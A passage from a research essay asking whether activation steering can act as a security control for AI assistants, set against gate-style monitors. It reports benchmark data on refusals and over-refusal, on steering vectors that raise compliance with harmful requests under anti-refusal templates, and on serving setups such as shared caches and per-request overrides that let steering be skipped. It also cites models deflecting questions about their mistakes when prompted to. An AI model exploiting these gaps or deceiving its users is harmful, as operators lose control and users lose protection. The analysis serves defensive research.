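- Never email personal data to a recipient who isn't on an approved list.
- Never let the day's transfers to any one recipient exceed a cap.
- After the user revokes access, send nothing more.

His Theorem 1 assumes that the gate receives reliable information about each action, such as whether a text contains personal data. If the policy permits at least some behaviour, the gate can then enforce it soundly and transparently if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate has the right kind of memory to determine whether the history so far is acceptable.

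One half of the proof describes a gate that tracks the history and refuses exactly those actions that would make it unacceptable. For the other half, suppose the policy is not a safety property. Then some endless run violates the policy, even though at every finite point the run could still have continued in a way that satisfied it. A transparent gate may not interfere with a run that could still satisfy the policy, so it allows every step and therefore the whole violating run.

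"Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is a rule of this sort. An edit automaton enforces it by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives. Ray's gate can't enforce it, because if the gate allows a payment, the money has gone whether or not a confirmation follows, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop one that would have been confirmed. The gate is therefore strictly weaker than an edit automaton. It can still enforce all three of the assistant's rules, although the one about personal data depends on a judgement that real classifiers sometimes get wrong.

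### Could a steering vector express the three rules?

The revocation rule needs one bit of memory, like Schneider's rule about files. A steering vector doesn't contain that bit, but ordinary software could keep it and switch on a "don't send" vector when the user revokes access. The vector would make the assistant less likely to send email, but the rule requires that it send none. By the time the software switches on the vector, it already has everything it needs to block the email tool outright.

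The spending cap is even harder to represent with a vector. Ray's gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and allows a transfer only if the total plus the new amount stays within the cap. With a cap of $500, it allows transfers of $300 and $150, refuses one of $100 because the total would reach $550, and would still allow one of $50. A vector might make the assistant thriftier in general, but that thrift wouldn't depend on how much the recipient had already been sent that day.

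More flexible steering doesn't obviously help. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) computes a separate strength for each activation it steers, but to enforce the daily transfer cap, that calculation would need information about the day's total. If the model supplies the total, enforcement depends on the model having seen every earlier transfer and added them up correctly. If outside software supplies it, that software could refuse the transfer itself.

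The rule about personal data is the most promising of the three for steering, because reluctance to reveal private details is a trait that might correspond to a direction. The approved list is not a trait, and a vector extracted before deployment cannot reflect changes to it. If the user approves a new accountant on Tuesday, the accountant's address should be treated differently than it was on Monday, but the vector will be the same. The list could be included in the prompt, but then the model would compare the addresses, and the vector would at most make it more careful.

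Real policies contain many rules. Schneider notes that several monitors running side by side enforce all their rules at once, but steering vectors interfere with one another. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that steering became less effective and the text less coherent as more traits were combined, even with the best method of combining them. It also reports that the steering strength may need retuning each time the number of traits grows.

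### Why steering is not a gate

Even if a rule corresponded neatly to a direction, steering could not block an output, because it only changes one activation into another and the model still produces a token.

The effect on the token is easiest to derive when engineers steer the last activation before the model computes its scores. Leaving aside any final rescaling, token $i$ has the score $z_i = w_i \cdot h$, where $w_i$ is a list of weights fixed in training. Replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ adds $\alpha\, w_i \cdot v$ to the score, and softmax turns this addition into a multiplication:

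$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\, e^{\alpha\, w_i \cdot v}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{\alpha\, w_j \cdot v}}$$

Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of choosing a token that begins a forbidden email and an 80 per cent chance of choosing one that begins a refusal. If steering lowers the forbidden token's score by 3.9 relative to the refusal token's, its probability drops to 0.5 per cent. Doubling that reduction lowers the probability to about 0.01 per cent, but no finite reduction makes it zero.

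Even unlimited steering strength cannot rule out a token completely. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses what happens in a transformer as the strength grows without bound. Because transformers rescale their activations between steps, the token scores settle at finite values that depend on the steering vector and no longer on the prompt, so every token keeps some chance of appearing. At moderate strengths, steering harder can even have the opposite of the intended effect. The paper proves that, in a simplified model, most tokens' probabilities rise to a peak and then fall as the strength increases, and that the peak's location varies with the context. It reports the same pattern in real language models for tokens related to the steered concept.

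The push also has to compete with the prompt. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model the probability $P$ of a behaviour as

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\kappa}$$

where $m$ is the steering strength, $N$ is the number of examples of the behaviour in the prompt, and the other terms are constants fitted to data. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 sample answers in the voice of, say, a psychopath, and the equation predicted closely how many it took to tip the model into that persona at each strength. Steering against the persona raised the number needed. Because the two effects simply add, however, enough examples can cancel a given push, at least over the moderate range of strengths where the equation holds. A spending cap doesn't behave like this: no amount of persuasive text in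 an email raises the total that the gate allows.

Conditional steering decides only whether to steer. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes a "gate" that weakens the steering on prompts unlike those in its reference data and switches it off for the most unfamiliar. This is sensible if the aim is to avoid damaging ordinary answers, but a security gate would normally refuse what it doesn't recognise.

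### Possible outputs and excluded ones

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the software samples from the full softmax distribution, every factor is above zero, and so is the product. Steering therefore leaves possible every finite text that the unsteered model could produce, unless the computer rounds a very small probability to zero. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) makes the same argument about training methods that only reweight a model's outputs. It also reports that harm rates levelled off above zero as output filters were given more computation. This result is weaker support than the argument, because the experiment used keyword matching to decide which outputs were harmful.

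An enforcement mechanism can be acceptable even if it leaves a positive probability of violation. Someone who guesses a random 128-bit key also has a positive chance of being right, but that chance is too small to worry about, and the key's length fixes it whatever the attacker sends. With steering, the chance of a violation depends on the prompt, which the attacker may write.

Most deployed software doesn't sample from the full distribution. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Top-k sampling, as *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) defines it, assigns exactly zero probability to every token outside the $k$ most likely. These methods make some outputs impossible, and steering can influence which ones. If $k$ is 50, steering that moves a forbidden token from 10th place to 60th excludes it.

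But the token is excluded because of its rank, which changes with the prompt. If it had started in 2nd place, the same push might have left it 30th and still available. The cut-off can also remove a token that the operator needs. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) constructs a model, of a type older than the transformer, that always ranks the end-of-text marker last. Its texts are certain to end eventually if every token can be sampled, but they never end if the sampling method drops even the single least likely token. Engineers can also ban chosen tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, but then the ban enforces the rule instead of the steering. The ban also applies to tokens rather than meanings, so a model that cannot produce a client's surname as one token may still be able to spell it out.

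### What a low violation rate amounts to

Suppose steering cuts the rate at which an assistant breaks a rule from 20 per cent of attempts to 0.5 per cent, a result few safety measures match. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one violation is as follows.

| Attempts | Without steering (20% each) | With steering (0.5% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 89% | 4.9% |
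| 100 | almost 100% | 39% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 99.3% |

The last figure is $1 - 0.995^{1000}$. Keeping the chance over 1,000 attempts to 1 per cent would require a rate of about 1 in 100,000 per attempt, about 500 times lower than steering achieved here.

The expected number of violations in 1,000 attempts still falls from 200 to 5, which is a great improvement unless the first violation does nearly all the damage. The table also assumes that every attempt tests the rule. If only one request in a hundred would lead the assistant towards a violation, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 requests is about 4.9 per cent.

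This formula applies to gates too, since Ray derives it, along with statistical certificates, for gates whose judge makes mistakes. If a gate's classifier misses 0.5 per cent of emails containing personal data, the rule about personal data fails just as often. The gate does better on the rest of the policy, because looking up an address, adding to a total and checking whether access has been revoked are exact operations, and their error rate can be zero.

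### Dispositions

Some of what people want from an assistant can't be written as an access rule. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tests steering on 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles, deception and manipulation. These behaviours show throughout a model's output, so there is often no single action for a gate to block.

A model that praises a user's weak essay may have honestly misjudged it, but the praise is flattery if the model would have criticised the same essay by someone else. Whether a response is flattery, like whether it leaks a secret, depends on a comparison between runs, so no monitor that watches a single conversation can enforce a rule against it. Steering changes how the model responds in every conversation, and it can narrow the gap between how the model reviews the user's essay and how it would review the same essay by someone else.

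Honesty is different in form, because a lie occurs at a definite point in a conversation. "Never state what you believe to be false" is arguably a safety property. But Theorem 1 requires a reliable way to tell whether a sentence is a lie, and no existing classifier provides one. Without it, the best available option may be a method that makes honest answers more common, as steering did in Herbster and colleagues' experiments.

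The two mechanisms can also work on different parts of the same incident. Suppose the payments assistant tries to exceed the cap, the gate blocks the transfer, and the user asks why the money hasn't arrived. The assistant might admit that it tried to overspend, or it might blame a fault at the bank. Neither reply breaks any of the three rules, but steering towards honesty could make the admission more likely.

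## Does steering produce the intended behaviour and leave the rest alone?

Herbster and colleagues put models in a position much like the payments assistant's, using a system prompt to instruct them to deflect questions about a mistake. For a second trait, compassion, they instructed the model to be dismissive and had the user describe an emotional difficulty. A safety measure for such cases must restore the honesty or compassion that the system prompt removed, and should leave the model's other behaviour alone, including its other safeguards.

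### Honesty and compassion under a malicious system prompt

The table gives the grader's average scores out of 100 when steering acted on both the prompt and the reply.

| | Llama-3.3-70B, honesty | Llama-3.3-70B, compassion | Qwen3.6-27B, honesty | Qwen3.6-27B, compassion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system prompt, no steering | 93 | 81 | 94 | 83 |
| Malicious system prompt, no steering | 24 | 25 | 31 | 20 |
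| Malicious, with fixed addition | 75 | 78 | 80 | 71 |
| Malicious, with target projection | 77 | 75 | 66 | 77 |
| Malicious, with mirroring | 62 | 71 | 54 | 78 |

Steering recovered at least 80 per cent of the lost compassion in every case, but only 37 to 78 per cent of the lost honesty. On the grader's honesty scale, scores of 76 to 89 mean good disclosure with minor hedging, 60 to 75 partial disclosure, and 45 to 59 non-committal avoidance. Partial disclosure is better than a lie, but it may still leave a user unaware of a security hole in their code.

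When Herbster and colleagues steered only the reply, Llama's honesty score reached just 38 to 42. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts writing. If so, much of the benefit comes from changing how the model processes its instructions, and an operator who steers only the reply loses that part of the benefit.

They also ran longer conversations in which an unsteered copy of the model played the user. These included 20 five-turn conversations about concealed failures and 40 ten-turn conversations with a distressed user. All three methods kept honesty and compassion up throughout, but fixed addition made the model repeat itself. In the compassion conversations, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a single reply rose from about 4 to 18 per cent by the ninth turn, and the text became less coherent. Target projection caused a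 smaller rise, and mirroring caused almost none. The unsteered model also showed some repetition across turns, which is normal in long conversations.

Steering also affected general ability. Without steering, Llama answered 82.2 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Honesty steering by mirroring lowered this to 78.9 per cent, while fixed addition lowered it by about 13 points and target projection by about 16. Compassion steering did less damage. Mirroring barely lowered the score, while target projection lowered it by about 4 points and fixed addition by about 7.

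Target projection did worst under honesty steering, even though it is supposed to leave acceptable activations alone. The problem was its threshold, which Herbster and colleagues set by comparing honest answers with dishonest ones. An exam question is neither, and on Llama many activations from neutral text fell on the dishonest side. The method then moved each of them to a target 36 standard deviations above the average for honest answers. That standard deviation describes averages over whole replies, which vary less than single tokens do, but the push is still large. Neutral text did not cause this problem on Qwen. Mirroring was the gentlest method overall, but it recovered the least honesty on both models.

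### Would a good prompt do as well?

A good system prompt without steering got the best scores in the table. An operator who controls the system prompt could write an honest one, and researchers disagree about whether steering can work as well.

*AxBench* (2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, using two sizes of the Gemma 2 model. Its score combines how well an answer expresses the concept, how fluent it is and whether it still follows the user's instruction. Prompting did best on average. One steering method, ReFT-r1, was competitive on the 2-billion-parameter model but fell well behind on the 9-billion-parameter one. Steering had an advantage in this test because each method was scored at its best-scoring strength for each concept.

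Later work has narrowed the gap. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) defend sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate features, which had scored poorly on the benchmark. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose the features, steering with them came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute. *Steer Like the LLM* trains steering to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations. This method beat prompting on two parts of the benchmark, although the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant to the request. Combining steering with a prompt also made models follow instructions better than the prompt alone did, though some models became somewhat less coherent.

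The most recent comparison suggests that how well steering works depends on what is being steered. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), prompting is still the strongest method on AxBench, but the paper's own steering method beats prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion across three models. This fits the earlier argument that steering suits dispositions better than explicit rules. A prompt can easily get a model to mention bridges, but it may be less effective at making the model truthful.

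*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises the benchmark because its concepts are often very fine-grained and its prompts don't target the concepts under test. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that the benchmark checks for side effects only on fluency and instruction following. A method could therefore score well on it while making the model more willing to help with a crime.

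Herbster and colleagues attribute much of steering's poor results to weak training examples and badly chosen layers. Their evidence includes results on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure. Target projection cut dishonest answers on this test by about 60 per cent, compared with 15 per cent in an earlier attempt by researchers at Anthropic. This shows that steering works better when done carefully, but it doesn't compare steering with a prompt.

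Steering may be useful as a security layer even if a good prompt works better on average. A company that hosts a model for business customers may let them write the system prompt, so it can't rely on that prompt being written in good faith. It could still apply its own steering vector to the model. Steering is most useful in cases like this, where someone else controls the prompt.

### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

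A refusal vector is most likely to disturb responses to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. General exams like MMLU contain few of these requests. Canesse and colleagues built PatchBench to test them.

The researchers began with 27,870 prompts from 37 public datasets, removed duplicates and unsuitable prompts by hand, and gave the remaining 15,314 to eight open models. An automated classifier found 6,380 cases in which a model had given an unsafe answer to a harmful request. A language model then ranked these cases by comparing them in pairs, and the researchers reviewed the top 200 for each model and kept 50. This left 400 verified failures, each a prompt that drew usable harmful help from a particular model. The selection matters because steering has nothing to fix when a model already refuses the prompt.

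For each failure, another language model wrote 29 neighbouring prompts. Nineteen keep the harmful intent but change the wording: ten paraphrases, two translations and seven variants in punctuation, capitals or spelling. The other ten are harmless requests, five with the same structure as the original and five that reuse its alarming words. If the original is about how to silence a pistol, one of the first five might be about how to quiet a lawnmower, and one of the second five about which countries regulate silencers.

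PatchBench's correction score is the percentage of harmful prompts (the original and its 19 variants) that the steered model refuses. Its preservation score is the percentage of the ten harmless neighbours that the model does not refuse. Canesse and colleagues tested four steering methods on four of the models, using each model's own 50 failures. Each cell below gives correction, then preservation.

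| Model | No steering | Always-on refusal vector | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 92.5 / 94.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 73.2 / 95.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.7 / 73.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 65.8 / 94.8 |

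Every method at least doubled the correction score, so steering produces refusals. The always-on vector produced them indiscriminately, making Gemma refuse more than 70 per cent of the harmless neighbours. With AlphaSteer, Qwen came close to refusing only the harmful prompts, but Gemma failed to refuse a third of them and Llama refused a quarter of the harmless ones.

Results on one model don't reliably predict results on another. On Llama-4-Scout, which is much larger at 109 billion parameters, AlphaSteer had the highest correction score (79.7) but the lowest preservation score (74.8). The always-on vector, which had changed too many harmless answers on the small models, preserved 94.5 per cent of them on Scout but corrected only 62.5 per cent of harmful ones.

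An operator has to measure both MMLU and preservation, because steering can lower one much more than the other. CAST on Llama 3.1 8B lowered MMLU by only 0.07 points, from 68.28 to 68.21, but lowered preservation by 26.3 points, from 97.1 to 70.8. An operator who ran only this standard check, MMLU, would think the steering had no side effects, although the model was refusing nearly three in ten of the harmless neighbours. By contrast, AdaSteer on Mistral lowered MMLU by almost 12 points but preservation by only 3.2.

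Canesse and colleagues also sorted the wrongful refusals by type. With AlphaSteer on Llama, most were refusals of requests structured like a harmful one, while with CAST on Gemma, they were more often refusals of requests that shared vocabulary with a harmful one. In both cases, the steering seems to have responded partly to the form of a request instead of its purpose.

The test conditions favoured the methods. Canesse and colleagues tuned them on separate prompts of the same kinds as the test prompts, and nobody wrote the harmful variants to defeat steering. The method with the best average correction still failed to produce a refusal for about one harmful prompt in ten. Garbled and evasive replies also count as non-refusals, so fewer than one in ten may have received a harmful answer. The classifier that detected refusals also made mistakes, agreeing with human reviewers on 92.6 per cent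 of a sample of 202 replies. PatchBench starts from prompts the model had already failed on, so its scores don't estimate how often steering fails on harmful requests in general.

### Steering one trait can weaken refusal

Over-refusal at least errs on the side of caution, but Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that steering can also make models less cautious. They steered six models, with between 3 and 32 billion parameters, towards traits with no obvious connection to refusal, including openness, self-awareness and sycophancy (the habit of telling users what they want to hear). They then sent the models harmful requests, either plain or inside one of two simple prompt templates that discourage refusal.

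Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The shifts were usually under 15 points for plain requests and often over 30 for requests with a template. In one extreme case, steering Qwen 14B towards self-awareness raised its compliance with harmful requests from 4 per cent to 42 per cent, and to 80 per cent when Li and colleagues added a simple attack. The meaning of a trait did not reliably predict its effect. For example, steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made models harder to attack, but also made Qwen models refuse more harmless requests.

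Li and colleagues attribute the effect to geometry: a vector for one trait may also point partly along the refusal direction or against it. For example, in two dimensions, let the refusal direction be $r = (0, 1)$ and a trait vector be $v = (3, -1)$. Adding $v$ moves an activation 3 units along the first axis, as the engineer intended, but also 1 unit away from refusal.

To test this explanation, they measured how many points the attack success rate changed per unit of steering strength for each vector. They then fitted a line relating this slope to the cosine similarity between the vector and the refusal direction:

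$$\text{slope} = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \cos(v, r)$$

With one of the templates, the line explained between 85 and 91 per cent of the variation on five of the six models, but only 2 per cent on the smallest, Qwen 3B. For Qwen 32B, $\gamma_1$ was about −193, so a vector with a cosine 0.1 higher had a slope about 19 points lower. Among the Qwen models, the line became steeper with size. If that trend continues, overlap that does little harm in a small test model could do much more harm in a large deployed one.

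The obvious fix is to remove the refusal direction from the vector before using it, which turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). In the experiments, this reduced the average shift in attack success by only 11 to 25 per cent, depending on the model. On Qwen 14B with one template, the average shift fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. If overlap with this direction caused the whole effect, removing it should have eliminated almost all of the shift. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves several directions, or that later layers recreate the removed part. The cosine may therefore be more useful for detecting a possible problem than for fixing the vector.

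A steering vector can weaken refusal even when a developer builds it from harmless data for an ordinary purpose. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, made one vector to reduce needless refusals and another to make models answer in JSON, a standard data format. The first vector lowered Llama-3-8B's refusals of harmless requests from 2 per cent to zero, but it also raised the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled from 2 to 38.5 per cent. The JSON vector raised that share from zero to 11.5 per cent on Llama-2-7B.

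Xiong and colleagues trace the damage to the first few tokens of a reply. A safety-trained model usually begins a refusal with a phrase such as "Sorry, I can't", and what it writes next tends to follow from that opening. The compliance and JSON vectors both made such openings less likely, and the measured change in token probabilities was largest at the start of the reply. JSON steering, for instance, favours an opening bracket over an apology. Including harmful prompts in the data for the compliance vector reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

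Steering had more alarming effects when the vectors were derived from bad training. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure code and recorded how this changed their activations. Adding the average change to the original models' activations made them give harmful answers on topics far from programming. On one set of harmful requests, steered Qwen2.5-32B gave coherent harmful answers to 57.5 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent without steering and 21.7 per cent for the fine-tuned model. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect. The results show that a vector from a bad source can do serious harm, but not that every steering vector is dangerous.

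### Reducing the collateral damage

Some researchers try to choose a push that disturbs less. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define the damage done by moving an activation from $h$ to $x$ as

$$J(x) = (x - h)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,(x - h)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how large activations usually are along each direction and which directions tend to be active together. Suppose that activations typically have a size of 3 along one axis and 1 along another, and that the two are unrelated. Moving by 1 along the first axis then carries a penalty of 9, and moving by 1 along the second carries a penalty of 1. The COAST method keeps the activation's length fixed, requires a chosen degree of alignment with the steering direction, and searches for the $x$ with the lowest penalty.

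On Qwen2.5-14B, this measure of damage tracked the loss of accuracy on six benchmarks, with correlations stronger than −0.9. At the same rate of steering success, COAST was up to 20 per cent more accurate than plain addition and slowed text generation by at most 4 per cent. But it barely improved on a simpler method that rotates the activation straight towards the target. Averaged over a range of strengths on Llama-3.1-8B, COAST had a success rate of 52.1 per cent and an accuracy of 65.7 per cent, compared with 51.7 and 66.0 per cent for the simpler method. Most of the gain over plain addition may therefore come from keeping the activation's length fixed.

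It isn't clear how far this helps with safety. Nguyen and colleagues steered models towards fulfilling harmful requests and counted each one fulfilled as a success, so they didn't show that COAST can add refusals without disturbing other behaviour. COAST's measure of disturbance could also miss what a defender most wants to protect. If $\Sigma$ comes from ordinary text, a direction that is active mainly on rare harmful requests may barely affect it, and COAST would then give little weight to disturbing that direction. Engineers can give chosen directions extra weight, which might prevent this, but they would first have to know which directions the model's refusals depend on.

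### When one safeguard weakens another

Engineers combine safeguards so that each catches some of what the others miss. Suppose a model fulfils 2 per cent of harmful requests and an output filter misses 10 per cent of the resulting answers. If the two fail independently, 0.2 per cent of harmful requests succeed. Now suppose the operator adds the vector meant to reduce needless refusals, and the share of harmful requests the model fulfils rises to 38.5 per cent, as it did on Llama-3-8B. The filter still misses only 10 per cent of the answers, but 3.85 per cent of harmful requests now succeed, about 19 times as many.

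Monitors like Schneider's can only block, so an engineer can add a check for one rule without weakening or having to re-examine the checks for the others. Steering offers no such guarantee, because it changes the model's reply and may produce one that safety training would have prevented.

This also enlarges the trusted computing base. The JSON vector is unrelated to refusal and works as intended, yet it can break the refusal policy, so anyone who relies on that policy has to trust the vector too. The same applies to a vector an operator installs for safety. Herbster and colleagues measured how honesty steering affects exam results and conversation but left refusal to future work. An operator who copies their method wouldn't know whether it makes the model easier or harder to talk into helping with a crime.

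Xiong and colleagues recommend attacking the steered model before release and testing it again whenever the vector, its strength or its layers change. This is sound advice for a single vector that is always on, but ten conditional vectors that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations. Methods such as AdaSteer compute a new strength for each prompt, which produces far too many configurations to test individually.

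## Does steering reach every behaviour that matters?

Complete mediation requires every relevant operation to pass through the check. For steering, this means that the vector must act on every forward pass (each run of the model over some tokens) and that, when it acts, it must affect everything the policy concerns. In the experiments so far, researchers ran the steering code themselves and knew that it was on. A company that serves a model to thousands of users can be less sure, because caches, backup servers and smaller models all handle part of the work. The two requirements are nearly the same for a file check, but a steering vector can meet the first without meeting the second.

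### Following a request through a server

Suppose a bank's assistant runs with an honesty vector at layer 26 of an 80-layer model, and a customer's message follows a long system prompt. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes the two phases in which the server runs the model. During prefill, the model processes the prompt and stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token at each layer. These are held in the key-value cache, and later tokens use them in their attention steps. During decoding, the model produces one token at a time and adds its key and value at each layer to the cache.

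An operator can steer both prompt processing and decoding, or only decoding, like Herbster and colleagues. If the operator steers only decoding, the prompt's keys and values stay unsteered, even when the software correctly adds the steering vector to every generated token.

Caching creates a less visible gap. Many requests begin with the same system prompt, so servers reuse its keys and values. vLLM, an open-source inference engine (software that runs models for many users at once), divides prompts into blocks and labels each with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash. When a new request produces a matching hash, the server reuses the stored block instead of recomputing it. According to vLLM's *prefix caching* documentation, the hash also includes other values that make a block unique, such as the identity of a fine-tuned adapter or the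 hash of an image, but its examples don't include steering vectors. If the hash doesn't reflect steering, a steered request can reuse blocks from an earlier unsteered one. The vector would still act on the customer's message and the reply, but beyond layer 26 the system prompt's keys and values would come from the unsteered model.

A shared cache can spread such a mistake between servers. A post by vLLM (2026) describes pooling one cache across model instances and machines, so that eight copies of a small model needn't each store the same system prompt. One server running without the steering vector could supply unsteered blocks to all the others. The method in *Knowledge Packs* (2026) adds the steering to the cached values once, when the cache is built, so steering has no overhead during generation. But anyone who can write to the cache can then change the steering, so the cache becomes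 part of the trusted computing base.

Servers also save time with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. In the standard version, the large model's probabilities determine which proposals it accepts. An unsteered draft model therefore reduces speed but not safety, as long as the steering code runs during the checking pass. If an operator loosens the acceptance rule for speed, some tokens that reflect the draft model's unsteered preferences reach the output. *Steering Pretrained Drafters during Speculative Decoding* (2025) calls ordinary steering methods largely unexplored in this setting.

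When the main server fails, a router may send the request to a backup that runs a compressed copy of the model. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) found that compression to 4 bits made a Qwen and a Ministral model propose more unsafe tool calls and a Llama model fewer, so an operator can't assume the copy behaves like the original. A backup with a different model can't use the same vector, because its activations have different coordinates. Bonás and colleagues had to fit a linear map on harmless inputs to transfer a vector from Llama's 8-billion-parameter version to its 70-billion one.

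Unsteered helper models can cause failures even if the main model is steered on every forward pass. Suppose a helper model summarises long conversations for the bank's assistant and leaves out the mistake that the customer is asking about. Even when steered towards honesty, the assistant can't disclose the mistake because it never received that information.

### How far engineering can close the gaps

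As of November 2026, vLLM doesn't let operators change a model's internal states, according to *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Their plug-in adds that ability. A configuration file sets the steering method, strength, layers and vector, and individual requests can override it. *EasySteer* (2025) also builds on vLLM and runs 5.5 to 11.4 times as fast as earlier steering frameworks. *vLLM-lens*, a UK government plug-in, takes the vector as an extra argument with each request. Because vLLM processes tokens from many users in one batch, the plug-in has to identify which tokens belong to each request and apply that request's vector only to them.

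These designs suit researchers, who want to change vectors freely, but they are the wrong default for a security layer, which should not let callers opt out. With vLLM-lens, a request that omits the argument runs unsteered. With vLLM Hook, a caller who controls the override could presumably set the strength to zero.

Ko and colleagues note that ordinary PyTorch hooks, pieces of code that run when a layer finishes, work only in "eager mode", where the software launches each GPU operation separately. Production servers often use CUDA graphs instead, which record a sequence of operations and replay it. A team's own steering hook could pass its tests in eager mode, then stop running when someone switches on graphs for speed, possibly without an error message. vLLM Hook builds steering into the graph by default.

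Careful engineering can solve all of these problems. The operator can keep the vector on the server, strip overrides from users' requests, and make the server refuse to start without the steering code. vLLM accepts a "salt" with each request and mixes it into the first cache block's hash, so that only requests with the same salt share blocks. A salt derived from the steering settings would keep steered and unsteered blocks apart. With fixed addition, adding the same vector at every token is the same as adding a constant to one layer's output, so engineers can store that constant with the weights and leave no separate code to skip. Conditional methods don't allow this, but the operator can log projections before and after steering to confirm that the code ran. An operator who takes these steps, including for backups and helpers, can reasonably expect steering to run on every pass.

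### What the training examples leave out

A difference of means captures only the contrasts present in the training examples, at the layer and token positions where engineers recorded the activations. If no example involves a tool call, there is no particular reason to expect the vector to affect one. Vectors sometimes carry over to new situations. The honesty vector that Herbster and colleagues built from scenarios about owning up to a mistake also reduced deception when models played *Among Us*, a game of hidden identities. But nobody can tell from a vector alone where it will carry over, so each kind of behaviour needs its own test.

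One way to reach more behaviours is to steer a model's whole character rather than a single trait. Lu and colleagues do this with the Assistant Axis, the direction in a model's activations from role-playing answers to default ones. They computed it for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, combining five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers per role. In all three models, the main difference between roles ran from bards and ghosts at one end to consultants and reviewers at the other. The default assistant was close to the consultants' end, and the Assistant Axis points roughly towards that end.

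Lu and colleagues tested when models leave this persona by having other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing help. All three drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, although no user was attempting a jailbreak. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the next reply's position, but very little of the change from the previous reply. Drift therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on the length of the conversation.

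Models that drift further from their default assistant character tend to give more harmful answers, but the correlation is only moderate. Lu and colleagues used 2,750 opening turns to put models into different roles and followed each with 440 harmful questions. Models near the assistant end of the axis very rarely gave harmful answers, and the correlation between position and harm was between 0.39 and 0.52. It wasn't higher because the axis measures distance from the default character, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. For example, the angel and demon roles lay about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

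Lu and colleagues then tested activation capping, which raises low projections to a floor, on 1,100 prompts that ask the model to adopt a persona willing to cause harm. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model, while the bare harmful questions succeeded at most 4.5 per cent of the time. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on Qwen and Llama. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence held up, and a few rose slightly. Still, a 60 per cent cut from those starting rates leaves about 26 to 35 successes per hundred attempts. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and the floor based on results from these same tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts.

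Their case studies show what capping does in longer conversations. In each, they replayed the same user messages with and without it:

- Qwen, playing a broker who arranges insider trading, gave unethical advice until a run of ordinary how-to questions brought it back towards the assistant. It then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns. With capping, it still took the role but refused harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives.
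- A user came to believe that they were uncovering a new kind of AI mind. Qwen encouraged the belief even after the user mentioned worried relatives. With capping, it hedged and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour.
- Two users in emotional distress withdrew from other people. Qwen promised to be a constant companion and missed a possible allusion to suicide, and Llama endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, both models suggested contact with other people, and Llama recognised the signs of serious distress.

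A gate would have had no action to block in these conversations, but four selected cases can't show how often capping helps. The user messages were also fixed in advance, so users couldn't push back against the capped replies.

### Reasoning before the answer

Lu and colleagues tested no models trained for reasoning, and they turned off Qwen's thinking mode. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that refusal in one such model depends on the written reasoning as well as on the activations. A vector made from answers given without reasoning may therefore miss part of what determines whether such a model refuses.

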